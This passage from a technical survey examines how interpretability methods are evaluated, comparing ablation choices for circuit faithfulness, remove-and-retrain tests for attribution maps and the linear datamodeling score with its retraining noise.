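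Hanna and colleagues expected mean ablation to give similar results to patching in practice, and the choice of method sometimes makes little difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a few attention heads with zeros, means or prompt-specific values reduced accuracy on the shifted sums to 0% in each case, and the model went back to ordinary addition with 100% accuracy.

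Redundant components are harder to identify. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tries to find IOI's backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, much as unit b takes over from a. It measures success with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time gave an AUC of 0.603 when the replacement values were zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with Gaussian noise and 0.753 with means. A ranking that accounts for joint ablation scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four replacements. In this test, the choice between single and joint ablation mattered more than the replacement value.

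Components can also score high on faithfulness under zero ablation even if removing them does relatively little damage. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), one selection of heads in a Llama model kept accuracy high when all other heads were set to zero, but zeroing the selection did much less damage than zeroing the paper's circuit. The paper suggests that other heads were redundant with the selection, or that zeroing those heads had removed interference.

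### Six choices and a moving score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, break an ablation test down into six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or sparse features |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or complete paths from input to output |
| Value | Zero, mean, resampled or noise |
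| Token positions | All positions, or only specified ones |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six choices in their ablation tests. Some of the differences are easy to miss. For example, restoring a circuit's activations in a corrupted run and corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run both test whether the circuit is sufficient. But in the restored run, clean information can also leave the circuit through edges outside it, which makes the test easier to pass.

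Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is m/b, without the subtraction of b′. They had ablated nodes, replacing them with means at specified token positions. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score. With specified token positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version is the closest match to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed.
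- Resampled values gave lower scores than means, and ablating at every token position lowered them further. Some combinations scored below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.
- The score rose with the number of prompts in the mean. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports that about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%. Its explanation is that a mean over so few prompts still favours particular wrong names.
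- The order of averaging mattered. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Percentages can get this large when the full model's difference is close to zero, but small denominators don't explain all the variation. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared the full output distributions and searched for the inputs where circuit and model differed most. The circuits for IOI and for completing Python docstrings both failed on ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

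For a third circuit, which recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, the baseline score depends on what replaces the activations. When Miller and colleagues replaced the whole model's activations with means, accuracy was about 33%, the same as random guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because these activations supply a wrong answer instead of merely removing the right one. The circuit itself also scored 0% with this replacement. This doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact and never claimed the circuit was complete.

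The choice between nodes and edges can also move scores the other way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits for copying a sequence in five models. A common test keeps every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit, including edges that the discovery algorithm rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. In IOI, by contrast, keeping fewer edges raised the score. Extra edges may help the answer or work against it, so neither test is always stricter.

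Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine the best circuit. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The edge is unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. The model therefore has two correct circuits, one for each ablation method, even though we know exactly how it works.

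### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to settle which replacement value to use by asking how well the model could perform at best without the component. They separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component carried, and only this damage reflects the component's importance. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put it in a state it never encountered in training.

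Their *optimal ablation* replaces the component with the constant

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the intact model's output on a random prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss between the two. In practice they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss. Such a replacement is a fixed or random choice among constants, so its expected loss is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

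For the median component on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the effect that these three standard methods measured was therefore spoofing, which comes from the replacement value. Optimal ablation also agreed best with counterfactual ablation on the ranking of components, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and 0.825 for mean ablation.

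The gap also appears in circuits. On IOI, the best 1,000-edge circuits under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than those under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than those under mean ablation and 88% lower than those under resampling.

Li and Janson also compared hand-built circuits with automatically optimised ones. Under the other ablation methods, optimised circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% less loss than the hand-built circuit on IOI, and 70–84% less on a task about completing a range of years. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size improved on the hand-built ones by only 29% and 42%. Li and Janson treat this as evidence for their metric, because people built those circuits from a detailed understanding of the model. The argument depends on the quality of the hand-built circuits, and the evidence for the IOI circuit itself depends on the choice of ablation.

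Optimal ablation best answers the question that Li and Janson pose, but its replacement values aren't neutral. Because the constants are trained on the task, they can supply whatever all its prompts have in common, such as a general push towards names. A circuit may then look sufficient partly because hundreds of tuned constants improve its output. Li and Janson limit this by using one constant per component instead of one per edge. The method also takes a lot of compute, and *MIB* could run it only on its smaller models.

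### When the method and the test use the same rule

Evaluators can leave out a training example, but they must give a removed pixel or activation some value. The options for activations closely match those for images. Zero ablation corresponds to a black patch, mean ablation to a patch of the average colour, and resampling to a patch from another photograph. But people can't easily see that something is wrong with an altered activation, as they can with an altered photograph.

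An ablation test needs a rule for replacing values, and a method can gain an advantage by using the same rule. *MIB* tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation. For IOI in GPT-2, circuits found with counterfactual values had a CMD of 0.03, while the same search method scored 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimised constants. *MIB* describes this as expected because the search conditions were closer to the test conditions. The benchmark also includes a model with a known circuit built in, so evaluators can check the chosen edges directly. On that model, the AUC was 0.73 for counterfactual values, 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimised constants. Counterfactual values therefore had no advantage when the test did not use counterfactual ablation, though this is only one model and the differences are small.

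Miller and colleagues found the same dependence in compiled models. Three discovery algorithms based on resampling recovered the "correct" circuit perfectly when resampling defined it, but failed when zero ablation did. A high score can therefore mean that a method found the mechanism or that it fits the test's replacement rule. To distinguish the two, evaluators can run each method with several rules and test it with several others, as Blücher and colleagues did for Shapley values on images.

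There are still good reasons to state a convention. *MIB* fixes the counterfactual prompt for every example because that prompt largely defines the task, and leaderboard entries that used different prompts would not be comparable. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models so that smaller circuits can carry out a task, uses counterfactual ablation for every circuit it compares. Under mean ablation, its circuits for the docstring task scored 0.00 on two models and 0.92 on a third. The paper accepts this limitation and notes that the reported number of edges doesn't mean the circuit would work with all other activity set to zero. Counterfactual ablation is enough for comparing circuit sizes under one rule, but someone who plans to delete the other attention heads to make the model smaller needs zero ablation, even if it produces unnatural activations, because a deleted head adds nothing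 to the sum that later layers read.

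## Remove-and-retrain

With a deletion curve, accuracy can fall because the removed pixels mattered or because the altered images are unfamiliar to the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified ImageNet photographs with 76.68% accuracy, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels in each image were replaced with the mean colour. New models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered images still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original model could not use it.

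Their solution, *remove-and-retrain* (ROAR), trains a new model after each removal:

1. Train a model on the original dataset.
2. Score every pixel of every image with the attribution method, in both the training set and the test set.
3. Replace the top-scored 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
4. Train a new model from random initial weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
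5. Train four more models in the same way and average the five accuracies.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

Lower accuracy after retraining counts as better attribution. Hooker and colleagues alter both the training and test sets so that the new model is tested on the same kind of image it was trained on. Their controls are a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the model. The study covered 18 estimators and three datasets, and it required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 training runs.

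They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features per example:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise.

The vectors a and d are fixed, and only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features carry z. All the features share the noise η, and each has its own separate noise ε. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and tested the worst ranking they could think of, which put the 12 features that lack z at the top. Removing features in that order without retraining made accuracy fall quickly, so the ranking looked good, but with retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

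### Worse than random

On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backprop (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) generally did no better than the random ranking, and usually did worse. Guided backprop was slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed, but not when more were removed. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the image, generally didn't help. Two variants did far better: squared SmoothGrad, which squares each noisy estimate before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the estimates.

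Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, *keep-and-retrain*, which keeps only the top-scored pixels and rewards high accuracy. The ImageNet results for the most extreme level of each test were:

| Ranking | Accuracy with top 90% removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41% | 53.38% |
| Squared SmoothGrad, from gradients | 11.09% | 63.25% |
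| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Gradients | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backprop | 70.38% | 71.03% |

The two tests rank these six in exactly opposite orders. Hooker and colleagues gave keep-and-retrain little weight because its scores fell in a narrow range, and they concluded that choosing pixels to keep is an easier task. But the table suggests why the basic methods did so badly at removal. Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the bottom 10%, and for guided backprop that bottom tenth was almost as useful to a new model as the top tenth, and both were more useful than a random tenth.

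A signed ranking puts the pixels with the most negative scores last, even though they can be highly relevant. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which moves such pixels to the top, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call this ranking problem the sign issue and prove that it can increase the information in the remaining pixels. Suppose wheels appear on both cars and lorries but are stronger evidence for "lorry". Removing the top-scored pixels then erases the wheels from the lorry photographs but leaves them in the car photographs, where their scores are negative. Only cars have wheels in the altered dataset, so a new model can use them to identify a car with certainty.

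Cai and colleagues favour keep-and-retrain, or removal by absolute score. In their small experiments, integrated gradients ranked first in every keep-based version of the test. They take this as evidence that the tests work, because integrated gradients should rank first in theory. This is weak support, since attribution methods with good theoretical properties are what the tests are supposed to check. On Swin-T, a transformer trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients were hardly distinguishable from random even in their preferred version.

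### Label information, for a new model

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses ROAR using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. A new model can generally reach higher accuracy when the altered images contain more information about their labels. ROAR therefore uses the accuracy of newly trained models to measure how much label information the dataset loses when pixels are removed according to a ranking.

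Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different model from the one that produced the scores. They argue that when accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This is plausible for photographs, but their artificial data show how the two can come apart. Working out the least-squares weights w for those data gives

w ∝ a − d · (a·d) / (|d|² + 0.01).

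The 12 features without z generally have non-zero weights, because the model uses them to estimate the shared noise η and subtract it. Replacing them without retraining impairs the original model's ability to subtract the noise, whereas a retrained model can cancel it using the other four features. Ranking the 12 first is therefore the worst way to remove label information, but it isn't obviously the worst description of the original model. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, accept that retraining evaluates an architecture, not a particular trained model.

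Researchers still draw stronger conclusions from the test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half the pixels with its method cut retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, lower than with any rival method. It treats this as proof that the method best identifies the features essential to the model's decisions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* claims only that ROAR is one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the change in distribution.

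### Redundant features

A correct ranking can fail the test if the data contain a substitute for the removed features. Suppose units a and b each reveal the label, and the original model relies only on a. A correct ranking puts a first, but after a is removed from every example, a new model learns to use b and accuracy stays high. Hooker and colleagues recognised this problem, and they test several removal levels partly because they hope accuracy will drop sharply once the last substitute is gone.

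Madsen and colleagues give the example of the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" leaves "liked", which is enough to classify the review as positive. Their *Recursive ROAR* removes a tenth of the words, retrains the model, and uses new scores from the retrained model to choose the next tenth. If the retrained model depends on "liked", that word should score high and be removed in the next round. On the artificial data, with a linear model's weights as the scores, the recursive version matched the ideal curve, while ordinary ROAR fell short of it.

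They then tested eight text datasets. On one made of long medical records about diabetes, gradient scores beat random only in the recursive version. This is evidence against Hooker and colleagues' judgment that recomputation is unnecessary for deep networks, at least for text with many repeated clues. Results also varied by task. For the language model RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored highest on film reviews and on a test of logical inference, but lowest on all three synthetic question-answering tasks.

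When the scores are recomputed each round, those from the second round onwards explain models trained on masked text. The later part of the curve therefore tests whether the attribution method works on a series of related models, rather than testing the explanation of the original model. This is useful for choosing a method but gives less evidence about any explanation already produced.

### The shape of the mask

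The pattern of missing pixels can reveal the label. Rong and colleagues imagine a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, so ROAR covers the left side in one class and the right side in the other. A new model can then predict the label from the position of the covered area, and its high accuracy makes the attribution look bad.

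They separate this effect from the information in the remaining pixels. If x′ is the altered image, C its label and M the mask that records which pixels are missing, the mutual information I satisfies

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the label information that the pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. I(C; M) is the label information in the mask, and I(C; M | x′) is what the mask adds once the altered image is known. If a model can recover the mask from the altered image, this last term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. Mean-coloured pixels are easy to spot, and Rong and colleagues trained a small network that found them almost without error.

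The leak was large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only on one attribution method's masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the same architecture on complete images.

Their alternative, *remove-and-debias* (ROAD), makes the missing pixels harder to spot. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Neighbouring pixels may also be missing, so the method solves all the equations together and then adds a little noise. For eight attribution methods, this changed the rank correlations between tests as follows:

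| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The ranking of attribution methods can depend heavily on which values replace the removed pixels. Among four related methods tested with retraining, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients ranked last under mean replacement when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least relevant were. With neighbour averages, it ranked first in both removal orders. Retraining changed the rankings little when neighbour averages were used, so Rong and colleagues dropped it, which cut the time to evaluate one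 method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

Madsen and colleagues found the same kind of leak in text. If ROAR removes "bad" from negative reviews because the word supports the negative label, its presence in another review suggests that the review is positive. They argue that leakage can make a method look worse than it is under ROAR, but never better. This doesn't hold for keep-and-retrain, where high accuracy earns a good score and a method could encode its prediction in its choice of what to keep. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposes EVAL-X to detect such encoding, using a single evaluator model that predicts the label from any subset of the input. But EVAL-X can miss it. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), a scheme that used the original model only for its predicted labels chose ten words from each film review and scored 83.7% on EVAL-X, which was high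 enough to escape detection.

Tabular data allows a simpler way to keep the mask from revealing labels. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) averages the scores over all training rows and removes the same columns from every row, so the mask is identical for all labels. However, the test then checks only the overall ranking of columns, not the explanations of individual rows.

### Smooth maps

Song and colleagues start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that altering a map without consulting the model cannot add information about the model. If Z stands for the model and the attribution method, X for the image, A for the original map and Ã for the altered one, then

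I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

Such an alteration can still improve the ROAR score. Their counterexample is an image of two random black-or-white pixels whose label is the value of the first pixel. The original map ranks either pixel first, depending on Z. When it ranks the second pixel first, ROAR removes that pixel and leaves the label visible. If the map is altered to always rank the first pixel first, it no longer depends on Z, but ROAR always removes the label and gives a perfect score. If Z is the pixel that the model relies on, the original map was correct every time, and its score was lower because it accurately described a model that had learned to use the wrong pixel.

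To see whether this happens with real photographs, Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps or replaced each score with the highest score nearby. They compared accuracy before and after across three datasets, nine maps and three removal levels. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the local maximum improved it in 74. ROAD was just as susceptible, with improvements in 78 and 76 comparisons respectively. These counts show only the direction of each change, and some changes were small.

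The effect of shape alone was much larger. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71.0% after removing half of each image as randomly scattered pixels, and 28.2% after removing a random rectangle of the same area. Neither way of choosing pixels uses the model. Scattered pixels have intact neighbours that contain much of the same information, while a rectangle removes the neighbours too. Across the attribution methods, the roughness of the map explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level.

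A better score after blurring can reflect a real improvement. The inequality limits what anyone could recover from a map, but ROAR uses only the order of the map's scores. The average of several noisy thermometer readings contains less information than the full list, yet it is usually a better estimate of the temperature than any single reading. Blurring may likewise bring a noisy ranking closer to the truth. The random rectangle's score is harder to explain this way, because the rectangle has no ranking to improve. Song and colleagues don't recommend abandoning ROAR, but they suggest reporting the roughness of the maps alongside the scores. Evaluators could also add random rectangles as a control, since any map that forms solid patches can beat scattered pixels too easily.

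ROAD is also no better than simple baselines at producing consistent rankings across a wider range of models and datasets, according to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. ROAD's neighbour averages reduce the leakage from masks, but neither they nor retraining can make all rankings agree.

### Retraining in data attribution

Training-data attribution also relies on retraining, but its scores are meant to predict the retrained model's output. ROAR retrains only to correct for the replacement pixels, and this changes the model that the scores were meant to explain.

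Redundancy has different implications for training-data and input attribution. If a training photograph has a near-duplicate, a leave-one-out effect of zero is correct. But if deleting a pixel has no effect in ROAR because the retrained model has learned to use a neighbouring pixel, the original model may still have depended on the deleted one.

Tests of data attribution remove training examples but leave the query intact, so they can measure the effect on that one output. ROAR alters every image, including all 1.28 million in the ImageNet training set, and measures average accuracy, so an attribution method can score well even if its map for a particular photograph is poor.

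### Pruning and fine-tuning components

For components, the nearest equivalent to ROAR is to remove the top-scored attention heads or neurons, retrain the model, and measure its performance. This test would be useless if retraining started from random initial weights, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. A network built without head 3 has the same expected performance as one built without head 7, so the result would depend on how many heads the evaluator removed from each layer, not on which ones. ROAR avoids this problem because a pixel's position and content are fixed before training.

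Evaluators would therefore have to *prune and fine-tune*, which means removing the components from the trained model and continuing training from its existing weights. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on a task, falls to 40% when the evaluator removes one head, and recovers to 88% after fine-tuning. The head may have done little, and accuracy may have dropped because later layers received unusual activations, which they adjusted to during fine-tuning. Or the head may have done essential work that other heads then learned to do. Both explanations fit the recovery, so it doesn't show what the head did in the original model.

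| | Remove-and-retrain | Retraining in data attribution | Prune and fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator removes | Pixels from all images | Training examples | Parts of a trained model |
| Purpose of further training | Get used to the replacement pixels | Produce the model that the scores are about | Adapt to the missing parts |
| Meaning of high accuracy afterwards | The remaining pixels still reveal the label | The model did not need those examples | The remaining parts can learn the task |

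Recovery after retraining is an even weaker test of importance for components than for pixels. ROAR can remove label information from the images, and retraining cannot restore it. Removing an attention head leaves the dataset unchanged, so the remaining network can relearn the head's function if it has enough capacity and training time. A longer fine-tuning run could therefore make the same head look less important.

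Restricting the training reduces this problem. For input attribution, Cai and colleagues freeze the hidden layers and fine-tune only the final classification layer. This keeps the test closer to the original model and makes it about 100 times faster than full keep-and-retrain. An evaluator could do the same after pruning, although the final layer might still learn to compensate for the missing component. Li and Janson's optimal ablation is stricter because it tunes only the constant that replaces the component. Full fine-tuning remains the right test for someone who wants a smaller network and will fine-tune it before use, since they need to know how well the pruned model performs after fine-tuning.

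## The linear datamodeling score

The brittleness test checks only the top of a method's ranking, and every method and query needs new training runs. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random subsets of the training data instead. It tests whether a method's scores predict how the output for a query changes from one subset to another. The evaluator chooses a *subset fraction* α and follows these steps:

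1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, each containing a fraction α of the examples.
2. Train R models on each subset, changing only the random seed, which controls such things as the initial weights and the order of the examples.
3. For each query, average the outputs of the R models trained on the same subset.
4. Add up the query's attribution scores for the examples in each subset. This sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
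5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the M predictions and the M averaged outputs.
6. Average the correlations over all queries.

For a query q, with s_i(q) as the score of training example i and v_r(S) as the output of the r-th model trained on S, this gives

LDS(q) = Spearman correlation over j = 1, …, M between Σ_{i∈S_j} s_i(q) and (1/R) Σ_r v_r(S_j).

Park and colleagues introduced the metric with α = 0.5, M = 100, R = 5 and 2,000 queries. This takes 500 training runs, but the same models can be reused for every query and attribution method. The software library *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes trained models with its benchmarks so that other researchers can skip the retraining. Settings vary somewhat between studies. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) keeps α = 0.5 and M = 100 but uses only 64 subsets for diffusion models, which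 generate images. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses between 5 and 100 training runs per subset.

Step 4 assumes that the effects of examples add up, as most attribution methods do. Park and colleagues chose an output that suits this assumption, the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)). For the language model BERT, they removed a function before the final layer that made outputs level off, because the LDS was higher without it. The LDS therefore depends partly on which output the evaluator tracks.

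### From datamodels to a metric

The LDS grew out of *Datamodels* (2022), in which Ilyas, Park and colleagues set out to predict the result of retraining. For each query, they fitted a *datamodel*, a linear regression that predicts the output from the list of examples in the training subset. A penalty sets most of its coefficients to zero, on the assumption that few training examples matter for any one query. For CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, they trained 300,000 small networks, which takes about a week on a machine with eight GPUs.

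On subsets not used for fitting, the predictions had a correlation of over 0.99 with outputs averaged over 100 retrainings. This figure pools all the queries, so it partly reflects differences in how easy the images are to classify. Such differences do not raise the LDS, because it uses a separate correlation for each query. Ilyas and colleagues also show a strong linear relationship for individual images.

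Park and colleagues turned this prediction task into a test for any attribution method by using the method's scores in place of the regression coefficients. Rank correlation suits this test because many methods produce scores that are not in the units of the output. Park and colleagues call datamodels an "oracle" for the LDS, since the regression fits the same outcomes that the LDS tests. They also designed their own method, TRAK, to do well on the LDS. TRAK averages over models trained on random subsets and chooses how many small scores to set to zero by maximising the LDS on a set of trained models.

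Predicting the effect of retraining is a reasonable aim, so this doesn't undermine TRAK's results. But it favours methods built around random subsets of the same size as those in the test, much as counterfactual ablation favours circuits found using counterfactual values.

### How the subset fraction can reverse a ranking

In the three-unit example, a and b are redundant and c always adds 0.4. If the units are training examples, the possible subsets are ab, ac and bc at α = 2/3, and a, b and c at α = 1/3. The leave-one-out scores were (0, 0, 0.4) and the average marginal effects were (0.5, 0.5, 0.4).

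| Subsets | Outputs | Leave-one-out predictions | LDS | Average-marginal predictions | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab, ac, bc | 1, 1.4, 1.4 | 0, 0.4, 0.4 | +1 | 1, 0.9, 0.9 | −1 |
| a, b, c | 1, 1, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.4 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | +1 |

Every subset of two contains a or b, so its output depends only on whether it contains c. Among subsets of one, {a} and {b} have higher outputs than {c}. Changing α therefore reverses the ranking of the two methods, even though the scores and the values v(S) stay the same.

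The example also shows that scores can have the wrong signs without lowering the LDS. All the subsets have the same size, so adding a constant to every score shifts every prediction equally and leaves the correlation unchanged. Subtracting 0.4 from the leave-one-out scores gives (−0.4, −0.4, 0), which wrongly marks a and b as harmful and c as irrelevant, but the LDS stays the same.

Even the best possible scores depend on α. A linear model with no constant term fits the outputs perfectly at α = 2/3 with the coefficients (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), and at α = 1/3 with (1, 1, 0.4). Ilyas and colleagues describe the same effect for real images. A photograph of a plane against a blue sky may have many similar training images, and a large random subset will nearly always contain enough of them to keep the output almost the same, so no single image gets much weight. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of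 the group, which reveals its effect. For an unusual photograph that depends on only a few training images, large subsets work better, because small ones leave out so many images at once that it is hard to tell which mattered.

There are examples of this in CIFAR-10. For one test image, the datamodel fitted at α = 0.1 gave high weights to a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel fitted at α = 0.5 missed. For other images, the larger fraction worked better.

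Rankings of methods seem more stable in practice than the toy example might suggest. Bae and colleagues found that rankings were typically consistent across values of α, though every method's score dropped sharply when the subsets left out only one example. When Park and colleagues tested TRAK on pictures of cats and dogs, queries with a high LDS at α = 0.5 also tended to have a high one at α = 0.75. This is weaker evidence because a test of one method can't show whether two methods would swap places.

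### Noise from retraining

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) works out how random differences between training runs affect the LDS. It starts with Pearson correlation because that is easier to analyse.

For a given query, let F(S) be the expected output over random seeds after training on subset S, and let G(S) be the method's prediction. The evaluator observes the average of R runs, which is F(S) plus residual noise. Let σ_F² be the variance of F(S) across subsets and σ_ε² the variance between runs on the same subset. The noise-to-signal ratio is then λ = σ_ε²/σ_F².

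The noise averages to zero and is independent of the attribution scores, so the covariance between predictions and observed outputs is still Cov(G, F). The variance of the observed outputs, however, rises from σ_F² to σ_F² + σ_ε²/R = σ_F²(1 + λ/R). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

observed correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Charles Spearman described this weakening, or *attenuation*, in 1904. Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three standard set-ups at α = 0.5: an image classifier trained from scratch, BERT fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). Applying the formula to their median values gives the following factors:

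| Dataset and model | Median λ | Factor at R = 1 | Factor at R = 5 | Runs per subset for a factor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 32 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 2 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 4 |

For the median CIFAR-10 image, changing the seed moves the output nearly twice as much, measured by standard deviation, as changing which half of the dataset the model trains on. With five runs per subset, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.77. The language models are probably less noisy partly because they start from pretrained weights.

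These factors affect comparisons between datasets. Park and colleagues reported an LDS of 0.271 for TRAK on CIFAR-10 and 0.416 on QNLI, and Vary and colleagues used the same training set-ups. Dividing these scores by the factors at R = 5 gives roughly 0.35 and 0.42, so retraining noise could account for about half the gap between the two datasets. This estimate is rough because λ varies between queries and the formula applies to Pearson correlation.

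Vary and colleagues convert a Pearson correlation r into a Spearman correlation with (6/π) arcsin(r/2), which is exact when predictions and outputs are jointly normal. For example, a Pearson correlation of 0.50 becomes a Spearman correlation of 0.48. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs, they found that the two measures differed by up to about 0.02, and that the normal approximation, adjusted for the number of subsets, predicted the Spearman value to within 0.006. The data were not perfectly normal, especially for WikiText-2.

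Noise also helps explain why leave-one-out tests are so difficult. If the effects of training examples are additive, the variance of the output across random subsets is proportional to nα(1 − α), where n is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, nα(1 − α) is 12,500 at α = 0.5 but only about 1 when each subset leaves out a single image. If the noise stays the same, λ rises from 3.43 to about 43,000, and with five runs per subset, a perfect method would have a correlation of about 0.01.

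Deng and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on neural networks. Six did clearly better than random by LDS, but none did at predicting leave-one-out effects. On logistic regression, where training is much less noisy, all nine beat random on both measures. Noise may be only part of the explanation, since many of these methods also rely on approximations that work better for simple models.

### Why retraining noise usually preserves the order

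The attenuation factor for a query depends on λ and R, not on the attribution method. If two methods have noise-free correlations of 0.50 and 0.40 on a typical CIFAR-10 query, these fall to about 0.39 and 0.31 with five runs per subset. The smaller gap is harder to detect, but the order of the methods stays the same.

However, this holds for each query separately, and the LDS averages over queries with different amounts of noise. Suppose that one query has no noise and another has λ/R = 3, which halves its correlations:

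| | Query without noise | Noisy query, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.20 | 0.70 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.275 |
| Method B | 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.40 → 0.325 |

Method A is better on average without noise, but method B has the higher measured LDS because it does well on the query that noise doesn't affect. The ranking can reverse like this only if the methods have different strengths on noisy and quiet queries. Evaluators can check for this by reporting results separately for queries with high and low λ.

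### Correcting for retraining noise

The usual way to reduce noise between runs is to average more runs per subset, but with a fixed compute budget this leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise variance, σ_ε², by measuring the variance between runs on each subset and averaging it over subsets. They then subtract σ_ε²/R, where R is the number of runs per subset, from the variance of the averaged outputs and recompute the correlation using the corrected variance.

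For example, suppose an evaluator trains two models per subset and finds a correlation of 0.30. The averaged outputs have a variance of 2.7 across subsets, and the variance between runs on the same subset is 3.4. Noise contributes 3.4/2 = 1.7 of the 2.7, leaving 1.0 for real differences between subsets. The corrected correlation is 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0), or about 0.49.

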